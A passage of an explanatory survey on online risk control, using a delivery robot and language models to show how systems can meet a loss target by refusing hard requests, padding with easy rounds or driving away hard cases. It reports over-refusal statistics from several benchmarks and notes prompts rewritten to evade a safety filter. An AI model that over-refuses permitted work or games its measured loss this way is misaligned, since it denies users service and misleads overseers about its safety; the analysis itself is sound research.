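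A bad start can push μ that high. Suppose the untrained robot causes an incident on 40% of requests, and μ rises after each batch of training by the excess over the limit, which is 0.35. After 100 batches μ is 35, and the robot learns to refuse. Its incident rate is now 0, so μ falls by only 0.05 per batch and takes another 100 batches to get back to 30. If training stops before then, the final policy meets the limit but does nothing. Longer training may not help, because a robot that always refuses gets no new driving experience and may never learn that slow driving has become worthwhile.

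### Refusal in language models

For a language model, the cautious option is to refuse a request. If the loss counts only harmful answers, a model that refuses everything has zero loss, so researchers also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Other language models sorted the answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe ones. On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. A small DeepSeek model refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of harmful ones. These two models fit a single scale from cautious to aggressive, but Qwen-2.5-7B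 was low on both rates, at 0.8% and 0.16%, and Airavata, an Indian model, was high on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

Across all 21 models, the correlation between refusal rate and harmful-answer rate was −0.03, so a high refusal rate was almost no help in predicting how a model would handle harmful requests. A model that refused everything would give no harmful answers, but otherwise the result depends on whether a model refuses the right requests. The harmful-answer rates are less reliable than the refusal rates, because the models that acted as judges often disagreed about them.

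Newer commercial models show a similar pattern. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 47 groups of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in each group were alike except for the target, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from the most tightly controlled germs and toxins, which the paper calls dual-use. A separate set of 15 prompts asked openly for something harmful. The rates below are the shares of answers that were refusals:

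| Model | Harmless tasks | Dual-use tasks | Openly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |

Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless tasks more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused every dual-use and openly harmful prompt. Weidener and colleagues measure discrimination as the refusal rate on dual-use tasks minus the rate on harmless tasks, so a model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Opus's score fell from 0.67 to 0.23 between the two versions. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79.

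These figures need some care. The dual-use tasks have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them isn't clearly right. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals in their own work. They attribute the Anthropic results to the whole service, including any filters around the model, rather than to the model alone. And 15 openly harmful prompts are little evidence of how models handle disguised requests, for which a wider margin might be useful.

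Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives that kind of reason for its own caution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company chose "a wider safety margin" because of the model's hacking abilities, and that its filters will keep blocking some harmless uses while it improves them. The underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. The caution therefore lies largely in the filters, whose threshold the designers choose. This is the case of a λ fixed low, because a long run of harmless requests does not loosen the filter until somebody changes it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports an extreme example from the previous version in June 2026, when the question "What is protein?" moved a user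 to a less capable model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

Successive models don't always trade one error for the other. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates among the company's recent models. Both results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

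Over-refusal can reduce safety when the person asking is defending something. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the model refused 12.2% of them outright. The rate was 43.8% for *system hardening*, which means closing weak points before an attacker finds them, and 34.3% for malware analysis. Requests to analyse logs contain few words associated with attacks, and the model refused none of them. The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the student had said they were defending the system.

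## Declining hard cases and adding easy ones

A system can lower its average loss by declining the few requests that cause most of the losses, or by taking on extra work that almost never goes wrong. Either way, it handles each kind of request as it did before, and only the mix of requests changes.

### One average over two kinds of round

Let h be the share of hard rounds, where the loss rate is high, and call the other rounds easy. Then

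average loss = h × (loss on hard rounds) + (1 − h) × (loss on easy rounds).

For the delivery robot, the hard rounds are the requests that lead through the crowded square. Suppose it always drives fast and has an incident rate of 30% in the square and 1% on the quiet streets. Its average incident rate is then 0.01 + 0.29h, where h is the share of hard rounds. This is 6.8% when h is 20%, and it falls to the 5% target when h is 0.04/0.29, or about 13.8%. Below that share, the robot meets its target even though it still causes an incident on 30% of its trips through the square.

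The conformal controller has the same threshold. With a step of 0.05, a fast trip on a quiet street raises λ by 0.002 on average, and a fast trip through the square lowers it by 0.0125. If there are more than 6.25 quiet trips for each trip through the square, λ tends to rise even at the fastest setting, and the controller never slows the robot down.

The share of hard rounds can fall because hard cases stop arriving. A system can also lower the share itself if it can decline hard cases or find more easy ones.

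### How to count a refusal

Suppose the robot refuses all 2,000 requests through the square and drives fast on the other 8,000. It causes 80 incidents. The operator can divide them by all 10,000 requests, which gives 0.8%, or by the 8,000 trips, which gives 1%. A stricter operator could count every refusal as a failure, which gives 20.8%. For comparison, the last column shows a robot that drives fast but refuses half of all requests at random:

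| Each refusal counts as | Refuses every request through the square | Refuses half of all requests at random |
|---|---|---|
| a round without loss | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| no round at all | 1.0% | 6.8% |
| a loss | 20.8% | 53.4% |

If refusals count as rounds without loss, any refusal helps. The robot can meet the 5% target by refusing about 26.5% of requests at random, without knowing which ones are dangerous. If refusals don't count as rounds, the loss rate is measured only on accepted requests, and statisticians call it the *selective risk*. Random refusals then don't help, but refusing hard requests does. To meet the target, the robot needs to refuse 720 of the 2,000 requests through the square, so that hard trips make up 1,280 of the 9,280 it accepts, or 13.8%. If refusals count as losses, no refusal can lower the rate.

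*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest count for prediction sets. In each round, the system either outputs a set or requests the true outcome, and a request counts as a miss. If it makes 100 requests in 1,000 rounds and 810 of its 900 sets contain the outcome, its coverage is 81% by this count and 90% among the sets it issued. The strict figure is never higher than coverage among issued sets, so a lower limit on the strict figure also holds for issued sets.

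The loss bound may no longer hold if refusals are left out, because refusing is a safe level only if a refusal counts as a round without loss. Without counting refusals, a robot whose first trip ends in an incident has a selective risk of 100%, and no number of refusals will change that. The controller also has no loss to react to when the robot refuses, so a robot that refuses everything will keep doing so.

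Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. Their language model either answers a question or replies "I don't know". They track the number of wrong answers minus α times the number of answers, so a refusal adds nothing, and they allow this total to grow in proportion to √T over T rounds. Dividing the total by the number of answers gives the excess selective risk. If the total is 100 after 10,000 questions, the excess is 1 percentage point if the model answered every question but 10 points if it answered only 1,000, so frequent refusals loosen the guarantee. A model that answers nothing still meets the target, because its selective risk is set to exactly α by convention. Lee and colleagues track the refusal rate separately.

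### Padding

The operator can also reach the target by adding easy rounds. Suppose the robot drives fast everywhere and makes 5,385 extra laps of the quiet streets with no parcel on board. The laps raise the number of incidents from 680 to about 734, but they also raise the number of rounds to 15,385, so the average falls from 6.8% to 4.8%. The robot now meets the target it had missed, although the streets are slightly more dangerous.

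This works because the target permits 0.05 incidents for every round, whatever the round is for. The laps raise the number of permitted incidents from 500 to 769 but cause only 54 themselves. The remaining 215 cover the excess from the square. 4,500 laps would be enough, or 3,600 if the robot drove them slowly and caused no incidents. A refusal that counts as a round without loss has the same effect on the average as a slow lap.

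Dividing by the number of parcels customers asked the robot to deliver prevents padding and gives a rate of 7.3%, higher than before the laps. Leaving refusals out of the count does not prevent padding, because the laps are real trips.

Padding with clean laps also lets the robot cause many incidents in quick succession later. Starting from λ = 1, where the robot already drives fast everywhere, 400 clean laps raise λ to 2, and the robot can then cause about 21 incidents before λ falls back to 1 and it starts to take more care. An operator can prevent this by capping λ at 1. The cap discards only clean rounds, unlike clipping αₜ at zero, so the upper limit on losses still holds. With the cap, padding helps only if the clean laps are spread among the hard requests.

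### What a refusal hides

Refusing requests also limits what the system can learn. Suppose the city puts up barriers in the square, and the incident rate for fast driving there drops from 30% to 3%. A robot that refuses every request to go through the square cannot learn that the rate has dropped.

Overcautious mistakes therefore last longer. Suppose the robot tries ten fast trips in a new district and refuses all later requests there if any of the ten causes an incident. If the true incident rate is 2%, well within the target, the robot still has about an 18% chance of giving up on the district, and it then makes no more trips there that could correct the mistake. If the true rate is 30%, there is about a 3% chance that all ten trips go well, but later incidents soon reveal the error.

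A conformal controller that counts refusals as rounds without loss returns to the square, because each refusal raises λ. It learns about the square by risking incidents there. If it doesn't count refusals, it needs another source of information about the square.

### Controlling losses with partial feedback

The long-run bound holds up surprisingly well when feedback is missing. The controller's update uses only the loss from the decision it made, so it doesn't depend on what other decisions would have caused. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) builds on this. In one example, a ride-sharing platform chooses which drivers to notify about a request. The platform observes the cost of notifying them and whether one of them took the ride, but not which other drivers would have accepted.

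The method keeps a weight on success that rises after a failure and falls after a success, as in adaptive conformal inference. It estimates the cost and success rate of each notification rule and picks the rule with the lowest value of cost − weight × success rate. When the weight reaches an upper limit, the platform notifies everybody, and when it falls to zero or below, the platform notifies nobody. These two limits keep the weight in a fixed range, so the success rate converges to the target on any sequence, even if every estimate is wrong.

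Low cost is harder to guarantee, because it depends on the estimates. The method estimates optimistically for rules it has rarely tried, so that it tries them again. If the requests are independent draws from one distribution, the total cost exceeds that of the best valid policy by an amount that grows roughly as √T. Gollapudi and colleagues cite impossibility results showing that no such guarantee is possible when the distribution can change over time.

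They also show how old evidence can mislead a method that caps the weight instead of notifying everybody. Suppose that notifying everybody costs 1, and that a rule costing 0.5 works 4,000 times in a row and then fails 1,000 times in a row. The rule's estimated success rate never drops below 80%, so with the weight capped at 2, its score is at most 0.5 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.1. Notifying everybody scores 1 − 2 = −1. The platform picks the option with the lower score, so it never notifies everybody and fails in all of the last 1,000 rounds.

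Controlling selective risk takes more information, because refusing cannot offset earlier errors. In Lee and colleagues' method, the model answers when its confidence is at or above a threshold. If it answers, the user's thumbs up or down also applies to every other threshold that would have let the same answer through. If it refuses, nobody learns whether the answer would have been right. The method therefore draws its threshold at random and gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to give. If a question had a 10% chance of getting an answer, the result counts about ten times. Over many rounds, this makes up for the missing feedback on average, though the estimates are noisy.

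The proof compares the method with a threshold that refuses everything. In simplified form, a correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer 1 and a refusal α, so refusing every one of T questions costs αT. Suppose that the method's total cost exceeds that of the best fixed threshold by at most R (this gap is the *regret*). If it gives N answers, then

wrong answers + α(T − N) ≤ αT + R,

and therefore

wrong answers ≤ αN + R.

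Since R grows like √T, the method's selective risk approaches α or less, provided it keeps answering a fixed share of questions. The result holds even if an adversary picks each question after seeing the earlier answers. The actual cost function also includes a small penalty for refusing, which favours thresholds that answer more often.

Prediction sets leave a slightly different gap in feedback. In Yang, Kim and Park (2026), *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, the system observes the true outcome only if the outcome falls in its set. After a hit, it can compute how every other threshold would have done. After a miss, all smaller sets would have missed too, but a larger set might have contained the outcome. The method scores larger sets as if they had also missed, then adds a bonus that is bigger for thresholds it rarely picks.

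The cautious option in this comparison is the full set, which never misses. With a 10% target, the penalty is 0.19 for a hit and 0.91 for a miss, plus a term for the size of the set. A method whose total penalty is close to the full set's cannot have missed often. But the size term shrinks as the run gets longer, so there is little reward for smaller sets. In a test on predicting aerofoil noise, the method missed less often than its 10% target allowed and produced larger sets than a rival that saw every outcome. In a test on 50,000 images, its miss rate approached the 15% target, even when the scores changed over time. The theorem does not guarantee this second result, because with these settings one of its terms alone allows the miss rate to exceed the target by about 36 percentage points.

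Skalse and colleagues consider the most extreme case, in which the system never learns anything about the sets it issues. It must therefore ask for the true outcome in some rounds, and it picks each round at random with probability 1/20 in a run of 8,000 rounds. From each answer, the method works out how every threshold would have done in that round and scales the result up by 20. Because the choice is random, the answers represent all the rounds rather than only those that looked difficult. Their guarantee is for expected coverage and holds for any sequence fixed in advance.

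They tested the method as a filter that sorts prompts to a language model into 14 categories, one for safe prompts and 13 for risks. On prompts rewritten to slip past a filter, the underlying classifier's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but coverage stayed above the theoretical minimum. However, with about 8,600 prompts and 32 thresholds, that minimum is 23 percentage points below the chosen setting. The assumption of a fixed sequence also matters here because real attackers can change their next prompt after seeing how the filter responds.

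Asking a person for the answer takes some time, whereas the robot can learn about fast driving in the square only by doing it. If it drove fast on a random one in every 20 requests through the square, it would make 100 fast trips and have about 30 incidents.

### Report cards on heart surgeons

Heart surgery offers evidence of what people do when their published failure rate depends on which cases they accept. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing hospital and surgeon rates in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

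In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) explain why surgeons might still avoid very ill patients. A surgeon usually knows more about a patient than the database records, so she can pick patients who are healthier than they look on paper. A weak surgeon gets nearly the same results as a strong one on healthy patients, so she can hide her lack of skill by treating them. When a surgeon has few patients, a couple of unlucky deaths can ruin her reputation.

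A death rate among operated patients cannot separate better surgery from healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed elderly Americans who went into hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. There were about 1.77 million of them from 1987 to 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so the report cards should have had little influence on who was in this group. The study compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states, and used hospital spending in the previous year to measure how ill patients were. It made two sets of estimates, which differ in whether the New York report cards took effect in 1991 or 1993:

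| Patients | Outcome | Estimated effect of report cards |
|---|---|---|
| All who had bypass surgery | Illness before surgery | 3.7% to 5.3% lower |
| | Death within a year | 1.0 to 1.2 points lower |
| Heart attack, not in hospital the year before | Bypass surgery within a year | 0.8 to 1.4 points higher |
| Heart attack, in hospital the year before | Bypass surgery within a year | almost unchanged |
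| | Angioplasty, a less invasive treatment, within a year | 1.5 to 1.7 points lower |
| | Return to hospital with heart failure | 2.1 points higher |
| | Death within a year | 0.4 to 0.8 points higher |

The death rate among surgery patients fell, but the additional operations went to healthier people, and sicker heart attack patients did worse. About 9.4% of all heart attack patients returned to hospital with heart failure within a year, so an increase of 2.1 points is large. The increase in deaths among sicker patients was statistically significant only in the estimate that used 1993. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

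They also found that teaching hospitals in the two states treated a growing share of the sickest patients, which suggests that the report cards helped match patients to suitable hospitals.

A more favourable study from Duke University, reported in California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, had found no evidence of reduced access to bypass surgery in New York and concluded that outcomes had "improved markedly". Dranove and colleagues found the same fall in deaths among operated patients but attribute it to the shift towards healthier ones. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, though other surveys found little effect on decisions.

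The study's evidence has weaknesses. Only two states had such report cards, so anything else that changed there in the same years could distort the results. When the study used only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison, the shift to healthier patients and the harm to sicker ones remained, but the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant. Heart attack patients made up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, and the data cover at most the first four years of the report cards.

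Later work left part of the dispute open. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) notes that it is hard to separate surgeons' choice of patients from patients' choice of hospitals, because both happen at the same time. It cites a 2012 study by Chen and Meinecke that found selection by providers when results were public, as Dranove and colleagues had, but also found improvements in quality. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* describes a review of New York's report cards by Jha and Epstein. The risk of death was 50% lower with higher-performing surgeons or at higher-rated hospitals, but ratings did not change how many patients a hospital attracted. This casts some doubt on whether patients used the ratings to choose, although a hospital can keep the same share of patients while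 treating sicker ones.

Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, not just those who had an operation. Patients whom surgeons turned away would then still count in the hospital's figures. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, and the study found no robust evidence that patient selection changed there. Heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. However, California and Wisconsin used less detailed data, and the researchers had not expected those states' report cards to have much effect.

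## Changing which situations arise

A robot that refuses requests or adds laps changes which rounds go into its average loss. A system can also change which requests people make. If a delivery robot's accidents frighten off everybody who lives beyond the crowded square, it stops getting hard requests and its average loss falls, even though it has refused nothing and driven no extra laps. *Steering* means influencing, by design or by accident, which situations arise in later rounds.

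### Why the loss bound still holds

The proof of the loss bound adds up the losses that happened, so it works the same way whatever caused them. Suppose each request depends on everything the robot has done so far, because an incident puts customers off and a good delivery attracts their neighbours. After 10,000 requests, there is still one list of 10,000 losses, and λ has been updated by the same rule after each. A guarantee like that of Skalse and colleagues does not cover this case, because it needs a sequence fixed in advance.

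The eventually safe assumption is harder to meet in a world that reacts to the robot. The cautious setting has to work whatever inputs arrive, including in every situation the robot could create. If months of reckless driving made residents so angry that they attacked the robot on 10% of requests, even when it refused and stayed parked, refusing would no longer keep the incident rate below 5%, and the bound would fail. An operator who relies on the theorem assumes that the robot can never make the world so hostile that caution stops working.

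### Early losses vanish from the average

A world that reacts is usually described with *states*. The state might be the number of people beyond the square who still order. In each round, the system takes an action a in state s and incurs a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1. The world then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The *long-run average cost* of a policy is the value that its expected average cost approaches as the number of rounds grows (or the highest value it keeps returning to, if it never settles).

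Any finite early phase drops out of this number. Let A be the total cost of the first N rounds, and let m be the average cost of all later rounds up to round T. Then

average over T rounds = (A + (T − N)m)/T = m + (A − Nm)/T.

Both A and Nm lie between 0 and N, so the last term lies between −N/T and N/T, and it shrinks to zero as T grows. The same argument works for random N if its expected value is finite.

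Two robots that behave alike in the same situations from round N + 1 onwards have the same long-run average loss, even if one caused an incident in every earlier round and the other caused none. A system that can reach an easy state and stay there therefore meets its target whenever the loss in that state is within the target, however much loss it incurs on the way.

### Emptying the square

Suppose the delivery robot's first 200 requests all lead through the square, and it drives so recklessly that every trip ends in an incident. Customers beyond the square stop ordering, so the other 9,800 requests lead down quiet streets, where the robot drives fast and has an incident on 1% of trips. The robot never refuses a request, and it has 200 + 98 = 298 incidents in 10,000 requests, or 2.98%. The total would be the same if the 200 trips were scattered among the first 1,000 requests.

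The sensible policy, which drives slowly in the square, has almost the same rate, 2.8%, but it makes 2,000 deliveries there. The 5% target would even allow 404 guaranteed incidents at the start, or 4,040 in a run of 100,000 requests.

The running average shows the damage for a while, since it is 100% after 200 requests and does not fall to 5% until request 4,950. A conformal controller with the earlier settings (a step of 0.05 and an allowance of 21) would not permit this start, because its bound caps incidents at 31 over the first 200 requests. But the bound would permit the same 200 incidents spread evenly over the first 4,500 requests. With about 43 incidents on the quiet streets, the total would be 243, below the cap of 246 at that point. Lekeufack and colleagues' general definition of long-term risk control is looser than their theorem. It allows any excess that grows more slowly than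 the number of rounds, including a fixed excess of 200 incidents.

Steering works only if the situation stays changed for long enough. Suppose the customers come back after every L quiet requests, and each time the robot drives them away with another 200 incidents. The robot's long-run rate is then (200 + 0.01L)/(200 + L), which is within the target only if L is at least 4,750.

### Customers who leave by themselves

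None of this requires a robot that plans ahead. Suppose 1,000 customers each order once a week, 200 of them from beyond the square, and anyone whose delivery causes an incident never orders again. One robot always drives fast. The other drives fast on quiet streets and slowly in the square. Neither changes its behaviour over ten weeks:

| Week | Square customers left, always fast | Incident rate, always fast | Square customers left, slow in the square | Incident rate, slow in the square |
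|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 6.8% | 200 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 98 | 4.2% | 162 | 2.5% |
| 7 | 24 | 1.9% | 106 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 1.3% | 77 | 1.9% |

The reckless robot's incident rate falls below the target in the third week and below the careful robot's in the seventh. This happens because it has lost more of the customers it endangers, while a trip through the square remains as dangerous as before. Over the ten weeks, the reckless robot causes about 271 incidents and the careful robot about 207, but the reckless robot's average incident rate is 3.3%, well within the target.

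A conformal controller would slow the reckless robot at first. Once the square's share of requests fell below the 13.8% threshold from the previous section, the controller would let the robot drive fast everywhere again.

In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues analysed this process for machine learning in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In their model, each group's size in the next period is the number of users who stay plus the number who join, and fewer users stay when their group's loss is high. Training that minimises the average loss over current users favours the larger group. The smaller group gets worse service and shrinks, so it counts for even less in the next round of training. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this can make a model unfair even if it served both groups equally well at first.

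One proposed remedy is to minimise the worst loss over all mixtures of users close to the current one. This limits the smaller group's loss in every period, and the designer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It also improved satisfaction among minority users in a text completion test.

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on predictions that affect their own data, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) list this process among the main kinds of feedback. They call it a sampling feedback loop, a term from an earlier classification, and note that in extreme cases a group disappears from the training data. After that, the data contain no record of the loss that drove the group away.

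### An incentive to shift one's own inputs

Some training methods reward a learner for changing its inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner causes. The paper distinguishes the ability to cause such a change from the incentive to do so.

A recommender system that learns to predict the next click gets no reward for simplifying its users' tastes if training scores each prediction separately. But designers often run several versions side by side and copy the ones that have done best over a longer period. This selection favours versions whose users have become easier to predict, even though nobody set that as a goal.

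Krueger and colleagues tested the idea in a small environment that resembles the prisoner's dilemma. One action always gave a higher reward in the current round but made the next round worse. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should always choose that action. When the researchers added an outer loop that copied the more successful learners in a population, some learners gave up immediate reward for better conditions later.

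An operator can easily create the same incentive. If she tries the two robots in the table in similar cities and keeps the one with the lower incident rate in week ten, she keeps the reckless one. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates learners among environments during training so that a learner doesn't benefit from its own changes. If the robots swapped cities every week, the careful robot would also get the emptied square, and the reckless one would lose its advantage.

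### Predictions that change the data

*Performative prediction* is the study of models whose predictions affect the data they are meant to predict. Fybish and Susnjak illustrate it with two hospital models. One estimates a patient's risk of death. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies as predicted. The other estimates the risk that a discharged patient will have to return to hospital. If the estimate is high, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return.

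If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, the harmful prediction counts as correct and the helpful one counts as an error. A learner that only has to keep this loss low does better by making self-fulfilling predictions.

The formal framework, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, assigns each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that arise when people use it. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on its own data:

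PR(θ) = expected value of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces. Retraining on the latest data no longer changes a stable model, so an engineer sees stability when a system settles down. A model can have one property without the other, because stability compares all models on one model's data rather than on the data each would produce.

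Suppose that each morning an app forecasts the chance θ that a town square will be lively that evening. People like lively places, so a higher forecast attracts more of them and raises the true chance, which is 0.1 + 0.8θ. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a lively evening and 0 for a dull one.

If the app always says 100%, 90% of evenings are lively and the average loss is 0.1. An engineer then sees that the forecast is too high and retrains the app, which now says 90%. This brings the true chance down to 82%, the next version says 82%, and so on. Each retraining closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%, where the forecast matches the frequency and retraining stops. But the average loss at a forecast of θ is

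0.25 − 0.6(θ − 0.5)²,

which is highest at 50%. The engineer has gone step by step from one of the two best forecasts to the worst one.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that stable models can maximise the performative risk, citing worst-case examples from papers published in 2021 and 2025. They also cite a classic theorem, which guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable model when the loss curves strongly enough and people react only moderately. The forecasting app meets these conditions, so its retraining converges, but that is no evidence that the resulting model is good.

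A weaker reaction removes the problem in this example. If the true chance is 0.4 + 0.2θ, the average loss is 0.25 + 0.6(θ − 0.5)², so the stable forecast of 50% is also the best. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that a stable model is close to an optimal one when deployment shifts the data only mildly.

Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk also has a drawback. With the strong reaction, forecasts of 0% and 100% both have a loss of 0.1, because each makes the evenings predictable. One of them keeps the square empty nine evenings out of ten, which matters a great deal to the cafés but doesn't change the loss.

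In some cases no stable model exists. In an example that Farina and Perdomo repeat from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise, so a model repeatedly retrained on the latest data alternates between forecasting 0 and 1 forever.

In their main result, Farina and Perdomo avoid this by choosing at random among models. They start with any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose total loss ends up close to that of the best fixed model on the same data. They run it for T rounds and then pick one of its T models at random. In expectation over the data, the mixture is stable up to an error of at most the regret divided by T. In the example, the forecasts of an algorithm that retrains on all past data approach one half, which is also the optimal forecast.

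Like the loss bound, this works however people react, even if the data depend on every model used so far, because the algorithm's guarantee covers data that respond to its choices. It also shares the loss bound's limitation, since the guarantee compares models on the data that arose and not on the data that another model would have produced. Policy regret, covered in a later section, accounts for that difference.

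Language models now take part in such loops. Gao and colleagues study a router, a program that chooses which language model answers each prompt. The router's choices determine which answers it sees and learns from. In their tests, conventional confidence regions had roughly the stated coverage for the best model on the current data but could have far lower coverage for the stable model. The conventional calculation includes only the current round's uncertainty, although errors in earlier rounds had already altered the data.

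### The dark room

Cognitive science has a well-known version of the worry that a learner will seek out predictable surroundings. According to one group of theories, brains work by reducing prediction error, the mismatch between what they expect to sense and what they sense. Critics object that a person could reduce this error most easily by finding a dark, silent room and staying there.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that an event is surprising only relative to a model of the world, and that an animal's model includes expectations about its own life. People expect to eat, move about and meet others. Somebody who stays in a dark room becomes hungry and lonely, and these states are unlikely under their model. Only a creature adapted to dark rooms would find one unsurprising for long.

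This answers the objection to the theory by widening what counts as prediction error. If the error covered only light and sound, the dark room would still be the best place to be. The robot's loss is similarly narrow because it counts only incidents. A designer could add something like hunger, for instance by counting a loss in any week with unusually few requests from beyond the square. To do so, she would have to decide which situations the robot ought to meet, which the section on coverage of situations discusses.

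Adaptive conformal inference has a two-sided coverage bound, so with a 10% target it misses 10% of outcomes in the long run wherever it operates. Moving to a more predictable environment makes its prediction sets smaller without lowering its miss rate, so the system looks better informed than it was.

### Methods that allow for a change of policy

Several recent methods estimate in advance how a new setting will change the data, and make the system less cautious only as far as that estimate allows. Because they start from a cautious setting, they could also stay there.

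Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, calibrate a threshold κ that makes a system more cautious as it rises. (They write it as λ, but in their paper a larger λ means more caution.) The target for the expected loss is α. The method assumes that

- the loss never rises as κ rises, and the highest threshold has no loss at all;
- the distribution of losses shifts by at most γ times the change in κ, where the size of a shift is the average distance by which losses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

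The method starts at the highest threshold and collects data there. It then moves to the lowest threshold κ′ for which

loss of κ′ on the current data + c + τ(κ − κ′) ≤ α.

Here c is a margin for sampling error, and τ, which should be at least γ, allows for the reaction to the change. Suppose κ is 1, α is 0.3, c is 0.035 and τ is 1. If a threshold of 0.8 would have given a loss of 0.06 on the current data, the sum is 0.295, which is below α, so the move is allowed. The method then collects new data at 0.8 and repeats the calculation until the steps become too small to matter.

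The user chooses δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on the data that each threshold produces stays at or below α at every step. The final loss is also at least α − Δα, where Δα is a shortfall the user accepts. This lower limit protects against retreat, because a system that stays at the highest threshold has zero loss and so doesn't meet it.

The protection applies only if the sampling margin is small compared with Δα. Otherwise the method cannot begin and returns the safe threshold. Li and colleagues tested the method on credit applications, with α = 0.3, Δα = 0.082, δ = 0.1 and 2,000 samples per step. In their simulation, applicants made themselves look less risky whenever this would get them approved automatically. The researchers calculated c with a fairly tight approximation. If they had used Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest option, with τ = 1, the same settings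 would have had no solution, and the method would have approved nobody automatically.

In the tests, the final loss stayed within the target whenever τ was at least γ, and also for some smaller values of τ. The user usually doesn't know γ and has to estimate it from knowledge of the field. The theory also assumes that the reaction depends only on the current threshold. Customers who leave for good after an incident don't fit this assumption, because their absence depends on how the system behaved earlier.

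*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from two policies, a safe one whose expected loss is within the target and a new one trained for higher reward. For each action, the method caps the new policy's probability at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy.

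Suppose every request leads through the square, where fast trips cause incidents 30% of the time and slow ones 10%:

| Policy | Fast | Slow | Refuse | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| Capped, β = 0.1 | 6.25% | 31.25% | 62.5% | 5% |
| Capped, β = 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| New | 80% | 15% | 5% | 25.5% |

With a target α of 5%, the cap β should be 0.1. The method finds the cap by estimating the loss from past data, giving more weight to actions that the capped policy would take more often. It adds a worst-case loss for the next round to this estimate and raises β until the estimated loss exceeds α. The expected loss is then at most α plus a term that is small if replacing one data point would barely change the chosen cap.

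Prinster and colleagues assume that the agent knows how likely each policy is to take each action, and that the contexts (here, the requests) keep coming from the same distribution. Their method therefore accounts for the change in what the robot does, but not for customers who respond by staying away or coming more often. If the contexts shift, Prinster and colleagues suggest recalibrating or tolerating some loss above the target.

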